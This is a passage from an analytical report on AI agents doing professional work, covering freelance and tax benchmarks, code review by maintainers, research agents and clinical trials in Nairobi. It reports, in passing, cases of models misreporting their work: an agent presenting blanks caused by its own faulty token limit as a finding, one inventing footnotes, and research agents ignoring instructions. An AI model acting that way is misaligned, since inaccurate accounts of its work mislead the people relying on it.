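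But the rise does not show that agents have gained professional judgment. In the October 2025 breakdown, between 40% and 53% of deliverables had no listed fault except a missing part or an unusable file. (The lower figure is what remains after subtracting the 45.6% of poor quality and the 14.8% with inconsistencies; the upper is the sum of the incomplete and corrupted shares.) If agents had only learnt to finish those deliverables and save them correctly, the automation rate could have passed 40% without better taste or judgment. That estimate is probably too high, because an evaluator who sees eight seconds of an eight-minute video cannot tell whether the rest would have been good.

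The Center for AI Safety's examples suggest that quality also improved. Fable 5 drew more accurate floor plans and made smoother animations than earlier models. When a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, its version was much better than previous attempts, but a professional would still have rejected it for the "low-effort rounded prong design" that held the stone. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables the Center showed would have passed as finished work.

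A new breakdown of why Fable 5.2 failed 59% of projects would be more informative than another rise in the total. If most of the remaining faults were broken files, better software could remove them. If evaluators were rejecting complete, competent work for reasons they struggled to explain, the case for a tacit gap would be stronger. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who used the model before its release, describes something closer to the second possibility. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that this makes them harder to describe. His view rests on personal use, and a fault can also be hard to describe because it is rare or complicated.

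### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has looked at such faults more closely by giving models its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three attempts by researcher Anson Ho in February to hand over parts of the job.

- Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were very different from the original's.
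- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a survey. The first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions and offered explanations without evidence.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing platform but invented the footnotes.

Ho gave Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and Ho would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch. Ho thought that weak data analysis and graphs, and a lack of information about Ho's preferences as a writer, held Claude back more than the quality of its prose did. The comments stated many of those preferences, yet the article still contained inaccuracies, so unstated preferences cannot explain the whole failure. Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article acceptably by the end of 2026, and an even chance by late 2028 or early 2029.

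Epoch expanded the experiment into its Automation Reports, the first of which appeared on 8 October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch staff marked the work by hand, using the standards they apply to human colleagues.

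The new employee's context makes this a useful test of unrecorded knowledge, because a newcomer can read the guidance and look at old work but has not yet learnt from months of colleagues' corrections. The test is also harder than a real newcomer's job, since a newcomer could ask a question or show somebody a draft. Epoch could separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of working without help by giving the same tasks to new staff under the same restrictions.

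In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would automate a task only if a model met 100% of the criteria, and by its standards every one of these deliverables needed revision or rejection. The score also doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the work alone, because they may have met the easier criteria. In research design, for example, they suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

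GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in its pilot experiment that an experienced researcher might have caught. Astra was evaluating other models and had to limit how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) each could use. It set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. If the blanks counted as wrong, a model that answered 90% of the remaining questions correctly would score only 70%, and a reader would blame the model's ability for failures caused by the token limit.

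Astra needed to know that blank answers may come from a faulty set-up, which many people have written down. Most experienced researchers have had a surprising result turn out to be their own mistake, and they check for mistakes before announcing a discovery. Astra may have known the rule but failed to see that it applied, just as the models in KWBench knew about signalling but valued the company anyway. Telling Astra in the prompt to investigate missing answers would test this explanation, but it would also remove most of the difficulty.

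Graphic design is a better example of a standard that people learn by looking. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, but the model produced a chart so full of information that it communicated little. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Design manuals warn against clutter, but deciding which facts to leave out of a particular chart takes judgment, which the model did not learn from the examples.

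The leading models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. A performance gap would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't cleanly measure one, because well-defined tasks are also easier to check. This lets a model find its own mistakes and makes it easier for developers to train on such tasks. An open-ended task may be hard for a model even if every relevant fact has been published.

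Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task. This is good evidence that the models can meet a real employer's standard on some work. But a test that drops tasks once models master them will keep showing that models fail. If Epoch had kept the chart as a twelfth task with a full score and counted all tasks equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68%.

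Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard. The six included the two models that led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41% of freelance projects in the same month that it fell short of Epoch's standard. The two results are compatible because Epoch requires a deliverable to meet every criterion, while a Remote Labor Index evaluator compares it with one freelancer's work, which took an average of 11 minutes in 2025. Epoch's staff also know what they will use the work for, so they may notice a misleading interpretation that an outside evaluator would miss, or object to a departure from house style that an outside client would not mind.

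### Tax advice that the client did not request

Tax work combines law and finance, and an adviser's knowledge of what to mention can be worth a lot of money to the client. Surge AI, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, released a tax edition of *DAYJOB* on 27 October 2026. It contains 50 assignments in areas such as partnerships, estates, international tax and disputes. Tax experts based the assignments on real work and wrote the records, expected results and grading criteria. Each assignment then went through three layers of expert review.

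The files are untidy, as a client's often are. The median assignment has 30 of them and the largest has 123, including tax returns, ledgers, contracts and emails. One client, who runs a company that services industrial silos, assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows work in five states. An adviser has to notice the discrepancy and realize that the company may owe tax elsewhere. Another assignment includes a photograph of a handwritten receipt, which the agent has to read and reconcile with the spending records.

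Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, so largely sound work can fail. The order of the three is uncertain. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, they passed 27, 24 and 23 times out of 250, and chance could easily produce such small differences.

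In one case, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US law lets a seller exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if the home was the seller's residence for at least two of the five years before the sale. Suppose Anna had lived there for several years and left at the end of August.

1. For a sale on 1 October 2026, the five years begin on 1 October 2021. She lived there for 35 months of them.
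2. For a sale on 1 January 2027, the five years begin on 1 January 2022, and the total is 32 months.
3. Each further month of delay removes another month of residence. After the end of August 2027 she has fewer than the required 24.

The AI agent correctly told Anna that both of her dates are safe. But if a January sale fell through, she would have about eight months to find another buyer before losing the exclusion. Losing it would cost her $37,500 on a profit of $250,000 taxed at 15%. OpenAI's Astra left out the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus included it every time.

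Astra assessed both dates correctly, so it could apply the residence rule, but it failed to warn Anna about a closely related danger she had not asked about. Good advisers often give such warnings without being able to list in advance everything they would warn about, so this part of their work is at least partly tacit. But the deadline follows from published law, and Opus's five successes show that a model can learn to raise it. Astra's omission is therefore evidence of a weakness in one model, not of a limit on AI in general. Surge AI chose this case from 50, enough that a few striking contrasts would be likely.

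Opus made a different mistake with a separating couple who wanted to divide their retirement accounts. It told them that they were not legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI describes this plan as resting on an unverified assumption. A careful adviser would first have established whether they were married. Opus noticed a question that Anna had not asked but failed to check a basic fact for this couple, which is one reason not to treat professional judgment as a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

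### Scoring by code, and who makes the tests

Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark from 2026, scores agents' work with code instead of human judges, so the same submission always gets the same mark and an agent cannot fail because an evaluator dislikes its style. But code can only check for what the people who wrote it anticipated. A program could look for the August 2027 deadline in the advice to Anna if somebody had listed it, as a rubric can, but it would be hard to write one that could tell Epoch's clean chart from the cluttered one. The Remote Labor Index's human evaluators can reject a deliverable for a fault that nobody foresaw, though they may disagree about what a reasonable client would accept. If a model did well under code and badly under human judges on the same work, it would be failing on something the code didn't check for.

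Benchmark makers also disagree about which professions to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O\*NET database. They argue that the strongest models are too expensive for much ordinary work, and that tests of those models should focus on the fields where they will have the greatest effect. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore includes law, finance, chip design and quantitative trading, but leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing expensive models, but it makes GDPx scores a poor estimate of how well AI does professional work as a whole.

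The 206 tasks in GDPx come from 14 companies that specialise in making data, and such companies also helped produce several other benchmarks. Scale AI co-developed the Remote Labor Index and runs its human evaluations, Surge AI publishes *DAYJOB*, and Snorkel AI created the tasks in GDPWorks. These firms have the experts and the experience to build realistic tests. They also have a commercial interest in the results, because AI developers who see a low score may conclude that they need more expert-made data. Developers announcing a new model have the opposite interest, and can choose to publish the benchmarks on which it does well.

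This can influence judgment calls, such as which tasks to include, how strict to make the pass mark and which failure to describe first in an announcement, but it doesn't make the scores false. Surge AI has put its tax assignments online, so outside tax advisers can judge whether the criteria are reasonable. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, but 230 are private, so outsiders cannot check most of the evaluators' verdicts.

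The trade in expert data also makes it harder to claim that the gap will last. A developer might buy thousands of tax files with experts' corrections and train a model on them, and its *DAYJOB* score might rise sharply. The score would be a poorer measure of how the model handles unfamiliar work, because the training files would resemble the test. But if the model also began to warn new clients about deadlines they had not mentioned, it would have learned from the corrections some of the judgment missing from the public record.

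## Software and engineering work that passes tests but fails expert review

Open-source software projects already publish many corrections of the kind an AI developer would have to buy from tax advisers. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose a change, called a pull request. The project's maintainers review the proposal, often ask for revisions, and decide whether to merge it into the main code. They also keep automatic tests that check whether the code does what it should. Researchers can therefore mark the same AI-written code twice, once with the tests and once by expert review. Any difference between the two marks must come from how the code was marked, because the code is the same.

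### Code that works but is not ready to merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a small comparison of this kind, *Research Update*, in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the original developers' tests for these changes. Its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

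METR's researchers then read the agent's code for 15 of the attempts and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. None was ready, including the four that had passed every test. The researchers sorted the faults into five types, and most attempts had several.

| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed them (11) | What the agent got wrong |
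|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 25% | 100% | A plain error |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% | A practice visible throughout the project |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% | A practice visible throughout the project |
| Formatting or typing faults | 75% | 73% | Usually a written rule |
| Other problems, such as code that is verbose, brittle or hard to read | 50% | 64% | Often an unwritten convention |

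The last column is an interpretation, since METR did not sort the faults by whether anyone had written the standard down. But the most common faults in the working code involve standards that an agent could have found in the project itself. Projects usually keep their formatting rules in a file so that a program can enforce them, and the neighbouring code shows that new functions come with tests and documentation. Only the last type of fault clearly depends on taste, and it affected two of the four attempts that passed.

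METR also checked for missing information, a rival explanation for poor performance at work. Its researchers read all 18 task descriptions and concluded that none required private knowledge, partly because the projects' developers discuss their work in public. The study is therefore good evidence that automatic tests check too little, but weak evidence about unrecorded knowledge. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than most software.

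Four working attempts are too few to estimate how often maintainers would reject code that passes tests. Even if maintainers accepted half of such code, they would reject all four attempts one time in sixteen.

A larger follow-up in March 2026 suggests that one half is about right. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the code for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that scores a model's code automatically.

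The maintainers, who were not told who had written each change, also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers scored the models relative to that rate. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, it would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed.

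Some of the rejected code failed to solve the problem or broke something elsewhere, and the tests missed these errors. Other code worked, but the maintainers objected to its quality. That category includes both departures from a project's stated standards and matters of style, so violations of unwritten conventions are not counted separately. It excludes missing tests, the most common fault in METR's earlier review, because the maintainers were told to ignore them.

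Newer models did not improve equally on tests and maintainer review. Claude Opus 4 passed many more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of its code because much of the additional working code was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so it had learnt some of what the maintainers were looking for. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

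The 68% figure also shows how loosely an expert standard can be defined. A maintainer had once approved all of those human changes, yet the reviewers sent back about a third, even though they rated the changes on average as 90% of the way to acceptance. Maintainers seem to agree fairly well about whether code is nearly good enough and less well about the finishing touches. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences could reflect how strict the reviewers were rather than how strict the projects are.

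These results all come from first drafts. A human contributor would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments, but the agents were not given that chance. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

Automated tests can also reject good code. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write tests to check one particular change, and that these can be too strict for a different but valid solution. Maintainers and contributors often settle what a change should do in long discussions, and the written problem may leave out what they decided. A model may fail a test only because it lacked that information. Wrongly rejected code seemed rare in the March 2026 study, where maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one.

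### Whether the tools saved developers time

METR had taken its 18 tasks from its own randomised trial of how AI affected the productivity of experienced open-source developers. In that trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down. The slowdown surprised METR because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's other tests, and many tasks in the trial were about that long.

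METR thinks the difference between working code and mergeable code explains part of the slowdown. Its researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 attempts ready to merge, or 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. Maintainers took about 78 minutes to do a whole task themselves. On these rough figures, a developer who started from the agent's attempt would save time only if describing the task, waiting and reading the result took less than 36 minutes in total.

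Developers' undocumented knowledge of their own code is another possible cause. METR's check of the 18 tasks counts against one version of this explanation, since the agent did not need private information to solve them. But maintainers may remember why an odd-looking function exists and know at once where a change belongs, while an agent has to search, and one of the two projects has eight million lines of code. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to skilled programmers who are new to the project. If AI sped up the newcomers and slowed down the maintainers, familiarity with the code would be a likely reason. The test would not show how much of that familiarity was undocumented, because maintainers can also save time by remembering the documentation.

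The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, and developers now work differently. METR (2026) reported in February that many now have agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. Suppose a developer needs an hour for a task without AI, but runs three agents side by side and finishes three such tasks in 90 minutes. Each task took half an hour longer from start to finish, but the developer did three hours' work in half the time. A trial can also miss the largest gains if developers withhold from it the tasks on which they most want AI's help.

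METR is changing the design of its trials and exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had also found that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Research that its own experts rejected

Much of the work behind a research paper is software engineering, but the paper itself has no set of tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separated the engineering from the research by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could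 not have memorised them or looked them up.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of new data no longer resembles the data a model usually handles. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewers.

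The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the eleven colleagues who gave the team predictions, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

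The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and close to their own first approaches. But the agents dismissed those ideas after small experiments on invented or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

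In some of these failures, the agents broke written rules. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review, and the agents ignored instructions about how long to explore. Nguyen objected to a plain error of reasoning. The agents' poor sense of which criticisms mattered comes closest to a gap in unwritten knowledge. AI reviewers had raised many of the faults that the authors later found most serious, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among many small complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They answered objections to the whole design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again.

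An experienced researcher can tell which objections are fatal to a paper and which need only a footnote. The agents had the objections in writing but did not distinguish between them. Some of Kirgis's co-authors attribute this to a lack of creativity or judgment, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. Giving the agents a ranked list of the criticisms would help to distinguish these explanations. If an agent redesigned its study once it was told which fault was fatal, it had lacked judgment about importance. If it kept adding caveats, the problem would be something else.

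The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders were not neutral, because they had already answered the same question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. No human researchers attempted the questions in six days, so the study compares the agents with people who had spent months on them. But more time might not have helped the agents, because both left over half of their model budget unspent.

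GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, produced work with similar faults when given the same data-table question. It did find real data to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, much of it on trying out ideas, and had little left for writing.

Agents can also choose their own questions. The agent described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated them acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright, so AI reviewers may be too generous.

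### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Most research consists of smaller jobs than writing a paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how well the company's agents handle such jobs. The agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the software that runs a finished model.

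The agents did much better at watching training runs than at working on inference code. This is surprising because watching a run seems like something a newcomer learns beside a colleague, while inference code is written down and a computer can test it. Perhaps most training runs fail in familiar ways, or perhaps the coding tasks were harder. Either way, a task that leaves a good record is not necessarily easy for a model.

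The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It will be higher than for their work as a whole if they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, and it will understate the agents' progress if they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve. OpenAI wrote in the September instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, whereas the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to make those judgments themselves.

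### Chips, hardware and the rest of engineering

As with software, engineers can test a chip design before manufacture by simulating the circuit and measuring its speed. But a finished chip is harder to correct than a program, so they have more reason to be careful about which designs they accept.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, a benchmark of 11 commercially valuable fields, has separate parts for chip design and hardware design. It lists three specialist companies that worked on the chip tasks and one, Beautiful Machines, that worked on the hardware tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model in both parts at the launch in early November 2026 and had the highest overall score, at 12%. They reported that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% overall and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

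GDPx's overall scores are a poor guide to chip design. They include cybersecurity and biology, where safety filters sometimes prevent a model from attempting a task, and law and finance, where almost every model scored zero at launch. GDPx's makers also set out to write very difficult tasks, which can rank the best models but do not show how much of a chip designer's ordinary work those models could do. The same caution applies to a chip-design benchmark that Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released in October 2026. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

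OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. Building a circuit into a chip is a stronger form of acceptance than giving it a passing grade on a benchmark. However, OpenAI was describing its own models and chip, and may have reported its successes more fully than its failures. Improving an existing circuit also gives a model a measurable goal, much as a proof checker does in mathematics.

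Other branches of engineering depend more on things calculations leave out. A bracket may pass every stress calculation and still be useless because nobody can reach the bolt with a spanner. An engineer who has assembled machines would probably notice this on the drawing.

Scores on chip tasks do not show how often practising mechanical, civil or electrical engineers would find such faults in AI designs. GDPval's public set has only five tasks for mechanical engineers, and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators judge architecture and product designs as a client would, without assessing whether they are safe to build. This is limited evidence for professions in which mistakes can injure people.

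Researchers could adapt the maintainers' study to fill the gap. Practising engineers would review a mix of AI designs that had passed the usual calculations and human designs that firms had approved, without knowing which were which. The human designs would be an essential baseline. Without the 68% acceptance rate for human code, the March 2026 study would have put the average difference between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates at 35 points instead of 24, and attributed disagreements among the maintainers to the models.

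## Trials and field studies with doctors, patients, lawyers and support staff

In a clinic, a law firm or a call centre, a person usually has to describe the problem to the model, read the answer and decide what to do with it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists three common trial comparisons: physicians against a model, physicians with a model against physicians without one, and a model alone against a model working with physicians. Most trials make the second comparison, which measures what the model adds to a person's work. Unless the researchers also test the model alone, they cannot separate its errors from people's trouble in using it.

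### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers also ran the models without participants. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until all three agreed on what the patient should do. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

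Participants played the patient, chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

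| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the doctors' course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The average success rate therefore fell by 26 percentage points when participants, rather than the researchers, described the case, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

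The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and only 43% of all answers were right. In a more informal summary, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming the condition but not for deciding what to do.

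To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some of the models' answers were also erratic. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

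Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Part of the first loss concerns professional skill. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was also built to ask questions, but these chatbots often answered incomplete descriptions without asking for more. However, medical schools teach history-taking from books as well as at the bedside, and instructing a chatbot to ask about certain symptoms before answering might recover much of the loss. The second loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain it well.

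The models' choice of a course of action is better evidence of a gap in judgment. They disagreed with the three doctors 44% of the time, even when given the whole scenario directly rather than through a patient. Deciding whether a headache justifies a trip to hospital depends on thresholds that doctors partly learn in practice and that vary between health systems. However, the four other doctors only listed conditions, so the trial doesn't show how often a doctor who hadn't helped to write the scenarios would have agreed with those three.

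The researchers also tested whether methods without human participants could have predicted these failures. They selected 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, the exam-style benchmark. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, but participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Simulated patients, played by a language model, didn't predict the results well either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

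Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the chatbots they tested are now two years old. A current model might ask better questions or give one clear recommendation, and either change could reduce the losses. The trial also had no group that talked to a doctor through the same chat window. If people in such a group misreported their symptoms and ignored the doctor's advice just as often, much of the failure would be due to remote consultation in general.

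### Doctors who trust a wrong answer

Physicians also have trouble using language models well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 licensed physicians who dealt with skin conditions in their work. Each completed 16 rounds with a model's help. The researchers knew that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions, but the invitations didn't mention this. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they relied on the model even when it was wrong.

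Because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong, they could isolate how people respond to bad advice. The findings also complicate the common argument that a professional should stay in charge because an expert's judgment will catch what the model misses. A physician may be able to spot an error but still miss it when the answer is fluent and includes references.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

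Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. During a visit, Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's electronic record each time the clinician completes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It then shows a green light for no concerns, a yellow light for advice the clinician may read, or a red light for advice the clinician must read before continuing.

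*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with AI Consult and some without. The study's 2026 conference abstract of the same title adds that Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups in blocks. Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

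The reviewing physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, and a reviewer may count a sensible decision as an error if the record doesn't explain it. Better notes could therefore account for some of the improvement, particularly the 32% fall in history-taking errors. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when physicians judged.

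Penda's account of building the tool shows how much its success depended on unrecorded knowledge. The designers first planned to run the check when a patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, they found that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda wrote a more lenient threshold into the prompt. It also added a summary of the relevant guidelines, details about its clinics and examples of what should trigger each alert colour.

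No medical exam would have tested whether GPT-4o knew these things. Penda's staff worked them out by watching the tool in use, and could then put them into a prompt. Nobody had tried to state this knowledge before, and the model could use it as soon as somebody did. An earlier version without this tuning, which clinicians had to open themselves, reached only about 60% of visits, and clinicians often ignored its correct advice.

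### Whether the patients did better

Korom and colleagues did not find clear evidence that fewer errors on paper led to healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with patients' health as the main outcome. An expert panel decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because a clinician who had the tool for one patient might remember its advice when treating the next. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and used a newer release of GPT-4o. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician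 decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) calls it one of the first randomised trials of its kind in the world.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Pipeline, supplied 585 patients to the control group and only 90 to the AI group. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

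The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Most primary care patients with a minor infection recover even if the clinician chooses the wrong drug. The researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

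Experts reviewed 2,000 of the records and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* explains that researchers can attribute a better note to the model fairly confidently, but that deaths, which matter far more, have many other causes. Conclusions about professional judgment therefore depend on the measure. Experts rated the clinicians' work considerably better with AI Consult, but it made no clear difference to patients' outcomes over the next two weeks.

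### When clinicians overruled the alerts

The same trial provides rare evidence of disagreements between clinicians and a model. If clinicians ignore an alert because they noticed something about the patient that isn't in the record, they are using knowledge that the model lacks.

The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases. Even if none of the 195 decisions to follow it completely were justified, the panel must have found at least 521 of the other 805 decisions (65%) unjustified.

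This counts against the idea that clinicians mostly overrule a model because they know better. But the panel, like the model, worked from what the clinicians had documented. A clinician might reasonably ignore an alert because the mother has said she cannot afford the test the model recommends, or because a child who seems ill from the notes is running around the room. If the clinician didn't type the reason, a reviewer would mark the decision as unjustified.

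Penda could settle much of this with little effort. A red alert already stops the clinician from continuing, so the software could prompt anyone who overrides it to enter a one-line reason. Reviewers could then judge the decisions with and without those reasons. If the reasons changed few verdicts, the clinicians probably had no good grounds, or none they could put into words.

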